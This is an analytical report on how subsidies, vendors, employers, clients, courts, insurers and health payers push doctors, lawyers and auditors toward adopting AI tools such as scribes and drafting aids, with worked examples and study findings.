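These dangers do not seem to have caused a wave of lawsuits. Quinn and colleagues (2012) studied 275 Massachusetts physicians who had faced 51 malpractice claims between them. Forty-nine claims concerned events before the physician adopted electronic records, and two concerned events afterwards. Adjusted for time, the rate of claims with electronic records was about a sixth of the rate without them. The numbers are small, and the study covered the years before HITECH, when adoption was voluntary. Doctors who choose new software early may also be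 more careful in other ways.

### How AI tools differ

Electronic record systems were so expensive that the government had to pay people to adopt them, whereas the AI tool OpenEvidence spread without any subsidy. HITECH let states count up to $25,000 in costs for buying and installing one doctor's system, plus $10,000 a year for running it. Two health lawyers writing in Physicians Practice note that AI is being adopted faster than record systems, which took ten years and $27 billion in incentives. Everson and colleagues put the final total at $38 billion.

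Because the government subsidized electronic health records, it could refuse to pay for software that lacked certain safety functions, and it could make doctors report how they used the software. It used that power mainly to check whether functions existed, and much less to check whether they were safe or usable in a working clinic. Nobody has even that much power over a free AI tool that a doctor downloads herself.

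The government has some influence over AI inside record systems because suppliers still want certification. From January 2025 it required suppliers to tell users how their built-in predictive tools were developed and tested. In December 2025 it proposed dropping that requirement.

Electronic health records may also have created the demand for AI. An AI scribe reduces the typing that HITECH helped to impose, and trials have since measured how much time it saves. A doctor who welcomes a scribe chooses freely in the sense that nobody has ordered her to use it, but she might have needed it less if the government had not first pushed her to use electronic records. Surveys of satisfaction with scribes cannot distinguish doctors' enthusiasm for AI from their dislike of electronic records.

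### Who controls the doctor's screen

Some people argue that electronic health records made AI easier to adopt by giving a few companies control of the screen doctors work from. In 2009, one certification body alone had approved more than 150 record products. At the end of 2024, Epic supplied 42% of American acute care hospitals and Oracle Health another 23%, according to the research company KLAS. HITECH may have hastened this concentration by rushing hospitals into buying, but hospital mergers also contributed, and nobody has shown how much the law caused.

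There is good evidence that hospitals tend to get AI from the company that already supplies their records. Nong and colleagues (2025) found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, which estimate risks such as the chance that a patient will deteriorate, and that 79% of those hospitals used models from their record supplier. Only 61% of the hospitals that used models had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients. Suppliers are also moving into AI scribes. Epic announced its own in August 2025, after its customers had been buying scribes from other companies for several years.

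This convenience can spread an unverified tool. Hundreds of hospitals used a model from Epic that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before outside researchers had published a large test of it. When Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on the records of more than 27,000 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, it missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, though it raised an alert for 18% of all hospital stays. Epic disputed the study's method. A hospital that had to choose and pay for such a model separately might have asked for such a test first.

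Still, OpenEvidence became popular without any control of the screen, since doctors can open it on their phones. The early scribes also came from outside companies, although they depended on record suppliers to let them put notes into the file. Control of the screen therefore probably matters more for tools that need to read or write the patient's record than for tools that only answer questions. When a tool needs the record, the record supplier can make its own version the easiest to use, and a hospital can switch it on for every doctor at once.

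## How do employers and clients make AI hard to refuse?

A hospital that switches on an AI tool for every doctor makes the tool convenient without requiring anyone to use it. Employers can go further by ordering staff to use AI, or by tying bonuses and promotions to its use. Clients can offer a fee too low to cover the work unless it is done with AI, and hospital managers can set schedules too tight for doctors to keep without it. How much pressure each of these puts on an individual depends heavily on the terms.

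### Orders to use AI

The law firm A&O Shearman requires each of its practice groups to spend at least 3% of its billable time building AI tools (Colliander, *Krävde AI-rabatt på advokatnotan*, 2026). This quota is part of a five-year, $1.1 billion AI plan that consists mostly of lawyers' time rather than cash (LawFuel, *A&O Shearman's $1.1bn AI Bet Is Paid Mostly in Billable Hours*, 2026). For a lawyer who bills 1,900 hours a year, 3% is 57 hours. But the quota applies to groups, so a sceptical lawyer could perhaps leave the work to keener colleagues. It also covers building tools, which is different from relying on them in a client's case.

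Nurses can have less choice. National Nurses United, the largest American nurses' union, surveyed more than 2,300 nurses in early 2024. Half said their employer used software to score how sick patients were, and about two thirds of the nurses in those workplaces said the scores did not match their own assessments. If a hospital uses such scores to decide how many nurses a ward needs, a nurse who distrusts the scores still has to work with the resulting staffing. The union opposes much of this software, so nurses with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

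In April 2024 members of the union demonstrated against AI outside a San Francisco hospital run by Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system. Kaiser replied that its clinicians, not its software, made the medical decisions. Therapists at Kaiser in Northern California, who belong to the National Union of Healthcare Workers, have sought contract terms to stop AI from replacing them. Their dispute is more about jobs than about being told to use a tool. Both unions have an interest in protecting jobs, but their members also see the software's mistakes firsthand.

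Kaiser's doctors seem to have had more freedom. The Permanente Medical Group, which employs them in Northern California, made an AI scribe available to about 10,000 doctors and other staff in October 2023. Tierney and colleagues (2024) reported that 3,442 doctors used it over the next ten weeks, so it seems many others felt able to wait.

Unionised staff can bargain over AI, but independent lawyers cannot legally agree among themselves to keep their fees up when rivals charge less. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975) that a minimum fee schedule for lawyers broke competition law.

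### Bonuses, training hours and promotions

Shoosmiths (2025), a British law firm, offered its staff a £1 million bonus pot if together they sent one million prompts in a year to Copilot, Microsoft's general AI assistant. According to Legal Futures' *Major firm offers staff £1m bonus for million AI prompts*, the firm said it would comfortably pass the target if everyone used Copilot four times a working day, and it promised to track use and share monthly updates. The Law Gazette reports that staff reached the target four months early, although the payout also depended on the firm's finances.

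The bonus put little financial pressure on any one person. Someone who sent four prompts a day for 220 days would have contributed 880 prompts, less than 0.1% of the target. A lawyer who never opened Copilot would hardly have affected the outcome and could still have shared the money if the firm considered her eligible. Any pressure she felt would have come mainly from colleagues and the monthly updates.

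Shoosmiths also said that staff used Copilot for jobs such as checking emails and summarising documents, not for tasks requiring legal expertise, so the million prompts are poor evidence that AI had changed the firm's legal work. The firm later set aside a second £1 million, this time linked to an internal accreditation in AI skills, according to City AM's *City law firm Shoosmiths invests extra £1m in firm's bonus pot*. This bonus is harder to earn with trivial prompts than the first.

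The American law firm Ropes & Gray (2025) rewards first-year lawyers for learning to use AI. They may spend 20% of their billable time, about 400 hours, on AI training. The firm requires 1,900 billable hours a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Policy Strategist Joins Ropes & Gray as Its First AI Chief*. A first-year who uses the full allowance therefore needs about 1,500 hours of other billable work, compared with 1,900 for one who declines it.

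The training includes evaluating new tools and writing prompts for client projects, according to the Law Gazette. In 2026 the firm also ran a contest in which 25 teams of junior lawyers and summer recruits built AI tools, and it counted their hours as fully billable. Elizabeth Reza, a partner, said this put the contest "on the same page" as their other work (Ropes & Gray, 2026). Holtzman Vogel, another American firm, lets lawyers in their first three years count up to 100 hours of AI training toward their billable hours.

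These schemes mostly make AI easier to adopt. A lawyer who has spent 400 hours testing AI tools should be better at spotting their mistakes, and might use them less as a result. A lawyer who declines to test them still has a harder year, but she spends the extra hours on client work that could help her career.

In February 2026 Accenture, a consulting company with almost 800,000 workers, began collecting data on how often some senior employees logged in to its AI tools each week. An internal email told associate directors and senior managers that promotion to leadership would require "regular adoption", according to The Irish Times' *Accenture links top-level promotions to use of its AI tools* (2026). The policy didn't require anyone to log in to keep their current job, but Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, had said the previous year that the company would "exit" staff who could not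 adapt to AI.

Two people familiar with the policy criticised the tools' usefulness, and one said they would quit immediately if it applied to them. Accenture said its strategy required adopting the latest tools to serve clients well. Executives at the Big Four accounting and consulting firms also said that senior managers and partners had been harder to persuade to use AI than junior staff. Their reluctance is some evidence that the pressure had an effect, since a company doesn't need to threaten the promotions of people who already use its tools.

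Accenture's policy did not cover staff in 12 European countries or those working on US federal contracts. If the exempt staff had the same tools as covered staff, Accenture could estimate the effect of the pressure by comparing how log-ins changed in the two groups after February 2026. Log-ins are a crude measure, though, because people can log in without using the tools for anything important.

Rewards based on log-ins or prompts also encourage people to fake their use. In a 2025 survey of American professionals by the recruitment company Howdy.com, about one in six said they sometimes pretended to use AI at work. But in a 2025 study of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, more than half of employees said they had hidden their use of AI and presented its output as their own. Neither survey was limited to medicine, law or accounting, but both give reason to distrust an employer's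 usage figures. A manager who relies on them could praise someone who only opens a chatbot each morning and overlook a colleague who secretly drafts whole reports with one.

### Fees and schedules that assume AI

Clients can pressure professionals to use AI without asking them to. Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citi told their law firms in 2026 that bills should fall because AI had made routine work faster, according to Colliander's *Storbankerna kräver AI-rabatt av advokatbyråerna* (2026). Citi has begun asking firms that bid for its work to state how much AI saves them. Its head of legal affairs, Adam Meshel, expects the cost of each deal to fall sharply, according to 金融界's *摩根士丹利和花旗要求律所降费 分享AI带来的效益* (2026), a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting. Morgan Stanley is moving much of its outside legal work to competitive bidding and alternatives to hourly billing, according to LawFuel's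 *Big Law Firms Have Been Keeping the AI Savings* (2026).

A firm that uses no AI could still win this work by accepting a smaller profit. But it would have trouble filling in Citi's form, and it would have to absorb the discount again on the next deal.

The demand extends beyond three banks. *Clients pressure firm and in-house lawyers to adopt legal AI* (Carolino, 2026) reports on a survey by DISCO, which sells legal software and so benefits from the claim that clients want lawyers to use AI. But many companies' written guidelines for their outside lawyers restrict AI use, often by requiring permission before a lawyer puts confidential documents into a tool. A firm may therefore have to offer a client prices based on AI use before the client has allowed it to use AI.

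Clients have not always got the discount. Law firms' hourly rates were still rising in the autumn of 2026, as Colliander (2026) describes in *Kunderna vill ha AI-rabatt*. But a client's bill can still fall when the rate rises. If a job that took ten hours at $500 now takes five hours at $600, the rate has gone up by 20% and the bill has fallen by 40%, from $5,000 to $3,000. A lawyer who bills by the hour must pass on the time saved to the client, because the American Bar Association's ethics opinion on AI allows her to charge only for the hours she worked.

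KPMG International, which coordinates KPMG's national audit firms, told its own auditor, Grant Thornton UK, to pass on the savings from AI and threatened to replace it if it did not cut its fee substantially. The fee fell 14%, from $416,000 in 2024 to $357,000 in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026).

AI may not account for the whole cut. KPMG also argued that its books were fairly simple and that Grant Thornton already knew them well. Meanwhile, average audit fees were rising in every European country but one, according to a survey published in November 2025. KPMG said that AI can create efficiencies but that developing and running it can add costs, and it will probably tell its own clients the same when they ask for a similar discount.

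Grant Thornton would have faced the lower fee whether or not AI had saved it any time. An auditor in that position who does not use AI, or finds that it saves little, has to absorb the loss or do less work. Doing less is risky because a skipped test may go unnoticed until the company collapses.

In medicine, a schedule can have the same effect as a fee. Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day for 20 minutes each and spends six minutes writing each note, for a working day of 520 minutes. An AI scribe cuts each note to four minutes, including checking, and her manager then uses the 40 minutes saved to add two appointments.

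With the scribe, she works 528 minutes, slightly longer than before she had it. A colleague who writes his own notes works 572 minutes, 52 minutes longer than before. He has good reason to start using the scribe, but it will only bring him back to roughly his original hours. Schedules like this do not seem to be the norm, since only a fifth of physicians in Doximity's August survey said AI had raised productivity expectations.

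### What a cheaper will does to the lawyer without AI

Competition can push fees down even if no client asks for a discount. Suppose a lawyer values her time at $120 an hour and takes five hours to write a will, so each will costs her $600. A $20 AI tool would cut the work to two hours and the cost to $260. If rivals who use AI lower their fee to $550, she must match them or lose clients. If she matches them without using AI, she loses $50 on every will.

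She will not go bankrupt at that price, because the $600 includes the value of her own time. Her pay has fallen from $120 an hour to $110, but her rivals can afford to keep cutting their prices.

| Fee for a will | Hourly pay without AI | Hourly pay with AI |
|---|---|---|
| $600 | $120 | $290 |
| $550 | $110 | $265 |
| $400 | $80 | $190 |
| $260 | $52 | $120 |

She loses the same $50 whether her rivals' $550 wills are better than hers, just as good or worse, as long as clients treat the two as equivalent.

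The two-hour estimate may also be too low. In Law360's *AI Speeds Up Litigation Tasks But Not Overall Pace Of Cases* (2026), litigators said that AI speeds up first drafts, but that they spend more time verifying research and revising because of its mistakes. If careful checking added two hours, the will would take four hours and cost $500. That would still be less than a will written without AI, but a fee below $500 would push the lawyer to skimp on checking. At $400, a lawyer who wanted to earn $120 an hour could spend only three hours and ten minutes on the will, so she would have to cut 50 minutes of checking.

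Price competition can make a tool hard to refuse and then hard to use carefully. The strength of this effect depends on how many rivals cut their fees. In July 2026, Law360's *As Law Firms Race To Adopt AI, Cost Concerns Grow* reported that law firm leaders faced mounting pressure to adopt AI or fall behind competitors, but were also struggling with the high price of legal technology. A firm that has just paid for an expensive system may prefer not to cut its fees.

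### When judges review the bill

Courts can also affect fees, because the losing side often has to pay some of the winner's legal costs and can ask a judge to reduce them. Commentators often cite *Cass v. 1410088 Ontario Inc.* (2018) as the case in which a Canadian judge penalised lawyers for not using AI. Kristen Cass said she had slipped in a bar in 2007 and injured her ankle. One of the companies she sued won completely and asked her to pay its costs, which included C$900 for legal research.

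Justice Whitten called that charge "problematic". He thought an experienced lawyer should already know this area of law, and that any research was part of the ordinary work of preparing the motion. The Canadian Technology Law Association's *Nine Hundred Dollar legal research charge disallowed on costs motion* (2019) reprints his further remark that if counsel had used "artificial intelligence sources", preparation time would no doubt have been much shorter.

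The remark about AI probably made little difference to the result. Law Times' *Judge says AI could have been used* reports that Whitten also cut the costs of an expert opinion, criticised the bill for a law student and said that 20 or 30 hours would have been enough for a motion on which the lawyers had spent 80. The company had claimed more than C$24,000 in expenses on top of its lawyers' fees, and he awarded it C$20,000 in total. CRIV Blog's *In Canada, Artificial Intelligence is coming… for your legal research fees?* (2018), by law librarians, suggests that the remark was not part of the binding reasoning. In the passage on AI, Whitten did not name a tool or estimate the hours it would have saved, and he was writing four years before ChatGPT appeared.

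Later judges wanted evidence. On 30 October 2026, the Tenth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, considered the bill of a law firm that had used AI. The manufacturer Flux Drive had sued several people over alleged theft of trade secrets. Three of them were dismissed from the case because the Colorado court had no jurisdiction over them, and state law entitled them to their legal costs of $114,663. Flux Drive argued that their lawyers' use of AI should have reduced the bill.

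Colliander reports that the court upheld the full amount. It accepted that AI can reduce the hours a case needs, but said that lawyers still have to verify the cases they cite and that Flux Drive had to prove the bill was inflated, which it had offered no evidence to do. The lawyer Michael Berman linked the ruling to what the researcher Joshua Yuvaraj calls the verification-value paradox, in which checking AI output often uses up the time that the AI saved.

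The Tenth Circuit did not have to decide what happens to lawyers who refuse AI, because the lawyers in its case had used it. A case in England's Patents Court came closer to that question. Earlier in 2026, a party asked Mr Justice Richards to cut its opponent's budget for disclosure, when each side searches for and hands over relevant documents, arguing that AI should make the search cheaper. He declined to cut the budget on that basis, for reasons similar to the Tenth Circuit's, according to *AI and Legal Costs* (Lee, 2026).

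In these rulings, courts did not penalize lawyers for working without AI, but that could change as evidence improves. If firms bidding for Citi's work put their AI savings in writing, an opponent who obtained the figures would have a much better argument than Flux Drive had.

### Can clients tell whether the work is good?

If clients can judge the legal work they buy, falling fees harm only slower lawyers, because clients would leave a firm whose AI drafts were bad and a careful lawyer could charge more. This check fails for what Michael Darby and Edi Karni (1973) called credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot easily judge even after buying them.

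A will is an almost pure example of a service whose price clients can see but whose quality they can hardly judge, because a badly worded will can look as tidy as a good one. If a clause leaves the house to the wrong person, the family will usually find out after the client has died, perhaps decades later. Suppose such a mistake costs the heirs $20,000. A client who saves $50 by choosing a cheaper will is worse off on average if that will is more than 0.25 percentage points more likely to contain one. If the fee fell from $600 to $260, the $340 saving would cover an added risk of up to 1.7 percentage points. Very few clients could tell whether a lawyer's AI system kept the added risk below either figure, and the lawyer might not know either.

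Citi is in a much better position because it employs its own lawyers, buys the same kinds of work repeatedly and can compare firms. It might still miss a flaw that matters only in a lawsuit years later, but it can ask how a firm checks its AI output and drop the firm if the answers are poor.

A buyer's expertise is not enough if others bear the loss. Few clients know more about auditing than KPMG, but audits also protect outsiders, such as investors and lenders, who take no part in negotiating the fee. A company's managers might even welcome a less thorough audit. Similarly, a hospital that shortens appointments gets the extra revenue, while the patient bears much of the harm if the doctor misses an error in the AI's note.

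A good objection to all this is that clients gain from lower fees, and that professionals have always had reasons to call cheap competition dangerous. Most American adults have no will, and some of them would pay $260 for one but not $600. Without an AI-assisted will, these people would have none, so even a somewhat riskier document could leave their families better off.

People who can't afford a lawyer may gain the most. In *Foster and Hitchens v Wargrave on Thames Housing Association* (2026), two tenants in their seventies fought a possession order on their home. They could not get legal aid or pay for advice, so they borrowed from a relative and spent £124 a month for a year on an AI legal research tool. They won their appeal on the meaning of a few words about electricity charges. Lee explains that the High Court then ordered the housing association to pay the full £1,488 for the subscription,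 but substantially reduced the tenants' claim for their own time.

The lawyer who loses $50 on each will has no right to protection from a cheaper service that is just as good. Her complaint is stronger if her rivals charge less because they have stopped checking the drafts. An independent reviewer could show clients the difference by counting the mistakes in a sample of finished wills from both kinds of firm, which would cost far less than discovering the mistakes after the clients die.

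## Do insurers push professionals towards AI or away from it?

A lawyer's liability insurer gains from her use of AI only if clients sue her less often or for smaller sums, not if AI cuts her work on a will from five hours to two. No liability insurer appears to require doctors or lawyers to use AI, and none appears to offer a lower premium for using it. The claim that liability insurers force professionals to adopt AI therefore has little support, and some now refuse to cover AI at all. Health payers do more to encourage AI, although they would mostly prefer doctors to bill less.

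### What liability insurers ask and advise

Malpractice insurers now consider law firms' use of AI when they agree on policies, according to a broker cited in Legaltech News' *AI Legal Malpractice?* (2025). Their questions about it seem undemanding so far. Another broker, Sean Burke, calls them "largely a check-the-box inquiry" in IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms*, though he expects firms without written AI procedures to lose the best terms within 12 to 18 months. Even if he is right, a firm that avoids AI could presumably satisfy its insurer with a one-line written ban.

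Medical malpractice insurers mostly advise doctors on how to use AI carefully. The Doctors Company, the largest physician-owned malpractice insurer in the United States, tells doctors to check every AI-drafted note, get patients' consent and let them decline, according to Physicians Practice's *Tech at warp speed* (2026). MedPro Group suggests trying an AI scribe on a small scale first. In *Establish Healthcare AI Governance*, the MPL Association, the malpractice insurers' trade body, says practices should start by asking whether AI is the right tool.

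ProAssurance's *The Future of Healthcare* (2026) warns that optimism about AI carries "an implicit pressure to adopt AI as quickly as possible", and says it is prudent to walk away from an unsuitable product. But in a section headed "'Optional' Means Go", it compares AI to a sports team's optional practices, which everyone is expected to attend, and says staff must be fully engaged once their organisation has chosen a tool. This advice would give little help to a doctor who distrusts the tool her clinic has bought.

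A few insurers have gone a little further. MagMutual has put its malpractice advice inside UpToDate, a widely used clinical reference tool (Kanich, 2025, *How clinical decision tools improve healthcare and potentially reduce malpractice risk*). It also informally studied whether ChatGPT could help emergency physicians with diagnosis, and *Can AI Reduce Malpractice Risk?*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the results were promising but limited. LMICK, which insures lawyers in Kentucky, listed ten AI platforms because policyholders kept asking about them, but endorsed none.

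Insurers have offered discounts for using software before. The undated web article *Are there medical malpractice premium credits for electronic management of health records?* reports that Midwest Medical Insurance Company gave 2% to 5% off to physician groups that had used electronic records for at least a year. On a $20,000 premium, that would be $400 to $1,000, far less than the government was paying doctors to use the same systems.

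### Do the new exclusions reach malpractice policies?

Most older policies do not mention AI, so they may cover losses from it by default. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Insurers dislike it because a fault in one AI system can produce thousands of similar claims at once, and because they have few past losses to base prices on.

The best-known response came from Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard forms that many American insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced three optional forms that exclude claims arising from generative AI. The forms change only commercial general liability policies, which cover a business for accidents such as a visitor's fall. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of one form, removes cover only for "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. A patient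 whose doctor missed a cancer would normally claim under the doctor's malpractice policy, which the forms don't change. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms, did not know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

W. R. Berkley wrote its AI exclusion for three kinds of policy, including errors and omissions insurance, which covers professionals for negligent work. The exclusion removes cover for claims arising from "any actual or alleged use" of AI by any person or entity, according to the wording reprinted in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*.

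This exclusion can apply even to a professional who refuses to use AI, because it includes her failure to spot content that someone else made with AI, such as a fabricated citation in a co-counsel's draft. Another clause excludes claims that she breached a duty "with respect to" the use of AI. An insurer might argue that this clause applies to a lawsuit accusing her of negligently failing to use AI, though a court could read it more narrowly.

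Exclusions like this were still unusual in professional policies in May 2026. Brokers told Insurance Insider US that they had seen sweeping exclusions on some policies for lawyers, architects and medical facilities, but that most professional policies did not mention AI. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November exclusions were spreading through both general and professional policies. In medicine, Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) reports that The Doctors Company had no AI exclusion in October 2025, while some competitors had added terms limiting cover to FDA-approved uses.

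An insurer may refuse a claim involving AI even if the policy has no AI exclusion. *Insurance Coverage Issues for Lawyers in the Era of Generative AI*, published by ALPS, which insures lawyers, warns that a lawyer who blindly relies on AI output may not have provided a "professional service", which is what the policy covers. A court might resist that argument, since people buy malpractice insurance to cover their own carelessness. Still, the warning gives lawyers a reason to check AI output, but not to start using AI.

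Exclusions deter professionals from using AI only if the professionals notice them. Lucas reports that most clients have not checked their cover. An employed doctor may never see the policy her hospital buys, so an exclusion could leave her exposed without changing how she uses AI.

### When insurers did change practice

In the 1980s, some liability insurers cut premiums for anaesthetists who used new monitors, although no trial had shown that the monitors saved lives. The insurers did have files on closed claims, which recorded what had gone wrong in each case. Reviewers of such files judged that better monitoring would have prevented about a third of the injuries.

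Cyber insurers went further and made multi-factor login a condition of cover. It requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. According to State of AI, a website without named authors, insurers first asked about it on applications in 2020 and were insisting on it by 2023. State of AI's *The AI Insurance Application Playbook* cites a 2025 analysis by the broker Marsh McLennan, in which companies with a strong form of multi-factor login were 9% less likely to suffer a breach. The difference is modest, and these companies may be more careful in other ways. But insurers had already paid for many break-ins when they imposed the requirement, and stolen passwords were an obvious weakness to fix.

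Insurers have no comparable record for AI. In October 2025 Deepika Srivastava of The Doctors Company told Medical Economics that no documented American malpractice case had yet centred on AI. A study by the broker Gallagher, cited by Insurance Journal, found that AI lawsuits of all kinds rose by 137% between 2024 and 2025, but the largest categories it reports are patents, copyright and privacy. Those cases provide little evidence about whether an AI scribe makes a doctor safer to insure.

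Suppose 7% of doctors face a claim each year and an AI tool cuts that by a tenth, to 6.3%. By a rough calculation, an insurer would have to follow about 20,000 doctors with the tool and 20,000 without it for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the tool prevented a third of claims, as reviewers hoped anaesthesia monitors would, about 1,600 doctors in each group would be enough. Patients often sue years after an injury, by which time the software may have changed several times.

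There is no obvious AI equivalent of multi-factor login. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, says standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents (Hinton 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*).

Monitors and login codes were also safety precautions, whereas people buy scribes and drafting tools mainly to save time. If insurers do start making demands, they are more likely to require someone to check the AI's output than to require the use of AI. A checking rule would raise the cost of using the tool. The exception would be a diagnostic tool that clearly reduced missed cancers, because a malpractice insurer would save money when doctors used it.

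### Can insurers act as regulators?

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can often control risk better than governments can. Insurers see thousands of claims, can charge careless customers more, and lose money if they misjudge a risk. On this view, an insurer that learned which AI tools prevented errors could reward doctors for using them long before a legislature acted.

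Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often lack the information or the incentive to make their customers safer. Research into safety is expensive, and competitors can copy the findings. An insurer can also protect itself without knowing which precautions work, by raising its prices or excluding the risk.

The response to AI so far fits Abraham and Schwarcz's view better. Adding a one-page exclusion costs an insurer far less than tracking 40,000 doctors. The anaesthesia example supports Ben-Shahar and Logue's view less than it seems to, because anaesthetists wrote the monitoring standards and insurers then rewarded them. Multi-factor login is stronger evidence for their view because insurers themselves made it a condition of cover.

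Competition could limit exclusions too. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal, expects insurers to adopt AI exclusions rapidly but notes that broad ones could make policies hard to sell when every business uses AI. Some insurers may prefer to cover AI for an extra premium, which would give them a reason to collect the claims data that the industry lacks.

### How payers' software creates demand for AI

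Health payers directly affect doctors' income. They can refuse a claim, require approval before treatment (prior authorisation), or pay for a simpler visit than the doctor billed (downcoding). HealthLeaders reports that payers have begun using AI to audit claims and issue denials, while hospitals use it for notes and billing codes.

Suppose an insurer moves a visit to a lower billing code and pays $40 less. If half of appeals succeed, an appeal is worth $20 on average. If writing one takes $30 of a clerk's time, the practice loses money by appealing, so it accepts the cut. If AI reduces the cost to $7, the practice gains an average of $13 per appeal. The insurer then receives many more appeals and has a stronger reason to automate its replies.

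Something similar seems to be happening with prior authorisation. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI Current Use and Potential Impact* (2026) draws on a January workshop with leaders of health systems, payers and technology companies. According to Pennic's *The AI Arms Race* (2026), the institute found that AI made work easier for individual organisations but did not lower costs across the system, because health systems and payers sent each other more requests and disputes.

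Downcoding also makes detailed notes more valuable. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) report in *Policy brief* that in October 2025 the insurer Cigna began automatically lowering many claims for the two most complex levels of visit unless the notes clearly supported them. A doctor who treats a complicated patient but writes only a brief note may lose money under this rule. An AI scribe gives her much better evidence because it records every problem the patient mentions. The rule therefore gives her a reason to buy one, even though Cigna did not ask her to and was trying to reduce the bills that scribes may inflate.

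Scribe companies advertise this benefit. Dai and colleagues describe how Ambience Healthcare now promotes its product as a way to improve revenue as well as save doctors time. *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* analysed clinicians' comments and found that many valued the tools more for meeting payment requirements than for speed.

### Do AI scribes raise bills?

The most careful study of billing so far found a small increase. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared 698 physicians who adopted a scribe at the University of California, San Francisco, with 867 who did not, before and after adoption. It measured billing in relative value units, the points Medicare uses to price medical work. Physicians with a scribe billed 0.04 more units per visit, worth about $1.30 at Medicare's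 2025 rate. They also saw 0.8 more patients a week. Their total billing rose by 1.81 units a week, or $3,044 a year, and payers did not deny more of their claims.

The physicians chose whether to use the scribe and faced no new productivity targets, so those who expected to benefit may have adopted it first. Holmgren and colleagues also could not tell whether the extra units reflected more care, more accurate billing or exaggeration. A larger study of more than 8,500 clinicians at five academic centres, including San Francisco, found a similar gain of at least $167 a month, according to mHealth Spot's *AI scribes boost doctor income by at least $167 per month*.

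Other figures are larger but less reliable. Riverside Health in Virginia reported an 11% rise in physicians' work units with a scribe made by Abridge, but Abridge published the result on its own website. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* followed six health systems from 2018 to 2024 and found that the share of new-patient visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. However, the study had no comparison group, the billing rules changed in 2021, and scribes became common only towards the end of the period.

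Payers blame hospitals' AI for much bigger sums. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents a large group of payers, linked AI-assisted coding to about $2.3 billion in extra spending over three years, according to HFMA (2026). In its most striking example, diagnoses of anaemia after heavy bleeding in childbirth rose at some hospitals from 4% of maternity admissions in 2022 to 12.3% in 2025, while blood transfusions barely changed. At the hospital system with the steepest rise, auditors found that fewer than a fifth of the cases met the clinical criteria, according to Fortune (2026).

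The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls such claims unsubstantiated and points to other causes, including an ageing population. Ageing cannot explain why the anaemia diagnosis tripled among new mothers in three years, but the timing does not prove that AI caused the rise. Hospitals' billing software is also a different product from the AI scribe in a doctor's office.

The two sides may disagree less in private. Trang (2026) reports that Caroline Pearson, who runs the Peterson institute, said investors, payers and health systems at its workshop all accepted that scribes were increasing the complexity of billing. They disagree about how much of the increase is justified. A health system executive cited by Advisory Board (2026) said doctors exhausted by paperwork often record only enough for a mid-level bill. A fuller note may therefore support a higher charge that was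 already warranted.

### What payers' cuts could do to doctors without a scribe

Payers can respond by auditing claims, downcoding visits or paying less for every visit. Dai and colleagues warn that late adopters could miss the early gains and then face lower rates that payers set after everyone else's bills rose.

Suppose a visit pays $100, an AI scribe adds $5 to the bill, and payers then cut all rates until the average payment is back to $100.

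| Share of doctors with a scribe | Payment per visit with a scribe | Payment per visit without one |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | $105.00 | $100.00 |
| Half | $102.44 | $97.56 |
| Almost all | $100.00 | $95.24 |

Once almost every doctor has a scribe, using one no longer raises pay above the original $100. But a doctor without one who sees 4,000 patients a year earns about $19,000 less than before. If scribes added only the $1.30 found in San Francisco, she would lose about $5,000. American doctors have little reason to refuse a scribe because of its price, since Doximity offers them one for free.

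This would come close to a de facto mandate, even though no payer had asked for AI. It would not affect every doctor, because some earn a fixed salary and others already write thorough notes by hand. No study yet seems to have shown that payers' cuts have reduced the pay of doctors without scribes. Payers could avoid the problem by changing what they audit. Dai and colleagues want audits to test whether care was medically necessary, so that a doctor who treats complicated patients but writes short notes would have less to fear.

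## How much was known about these AI tools when they spread?

Effectively forcing professionals to use a tool does less harm if the tool works well, and AI tools differ widely in how much independent evidence supports them. Swedish researchers have tested one AI mammography system on more than 50,000 women. Thousands of doctors were using AI scribes two years before anyone published a randomised trial of them. The free AI services that answer doctors' questions have excellent exam scores but little evidence from studies of patients.

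### How much time AI scribes save

More than 3,000 doctors at Kaiser's medical group in Northern California used an AI scribe in the last weeks of 2023. The first randomised trial appeared in November 2025, in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles randomly assigned 238 doctors to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use a rival scribe called Nabla, or write their notes as usual. Over two months, Nabla cut the time doctors spent on notes by 9.5% compared with the usual method. DAX cut it by 1.7%, which could easily be chance.

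Doctors used the scribes in about a third of their visits, so these averages may understate the scribes' effect when used. If all the time Nabla saved came from the 29.5% of visits in which doctors used it, and all notes take about equally long, it cut the time spent on those notes by roughly a third. But doctors may have picked the visits that suited it best.

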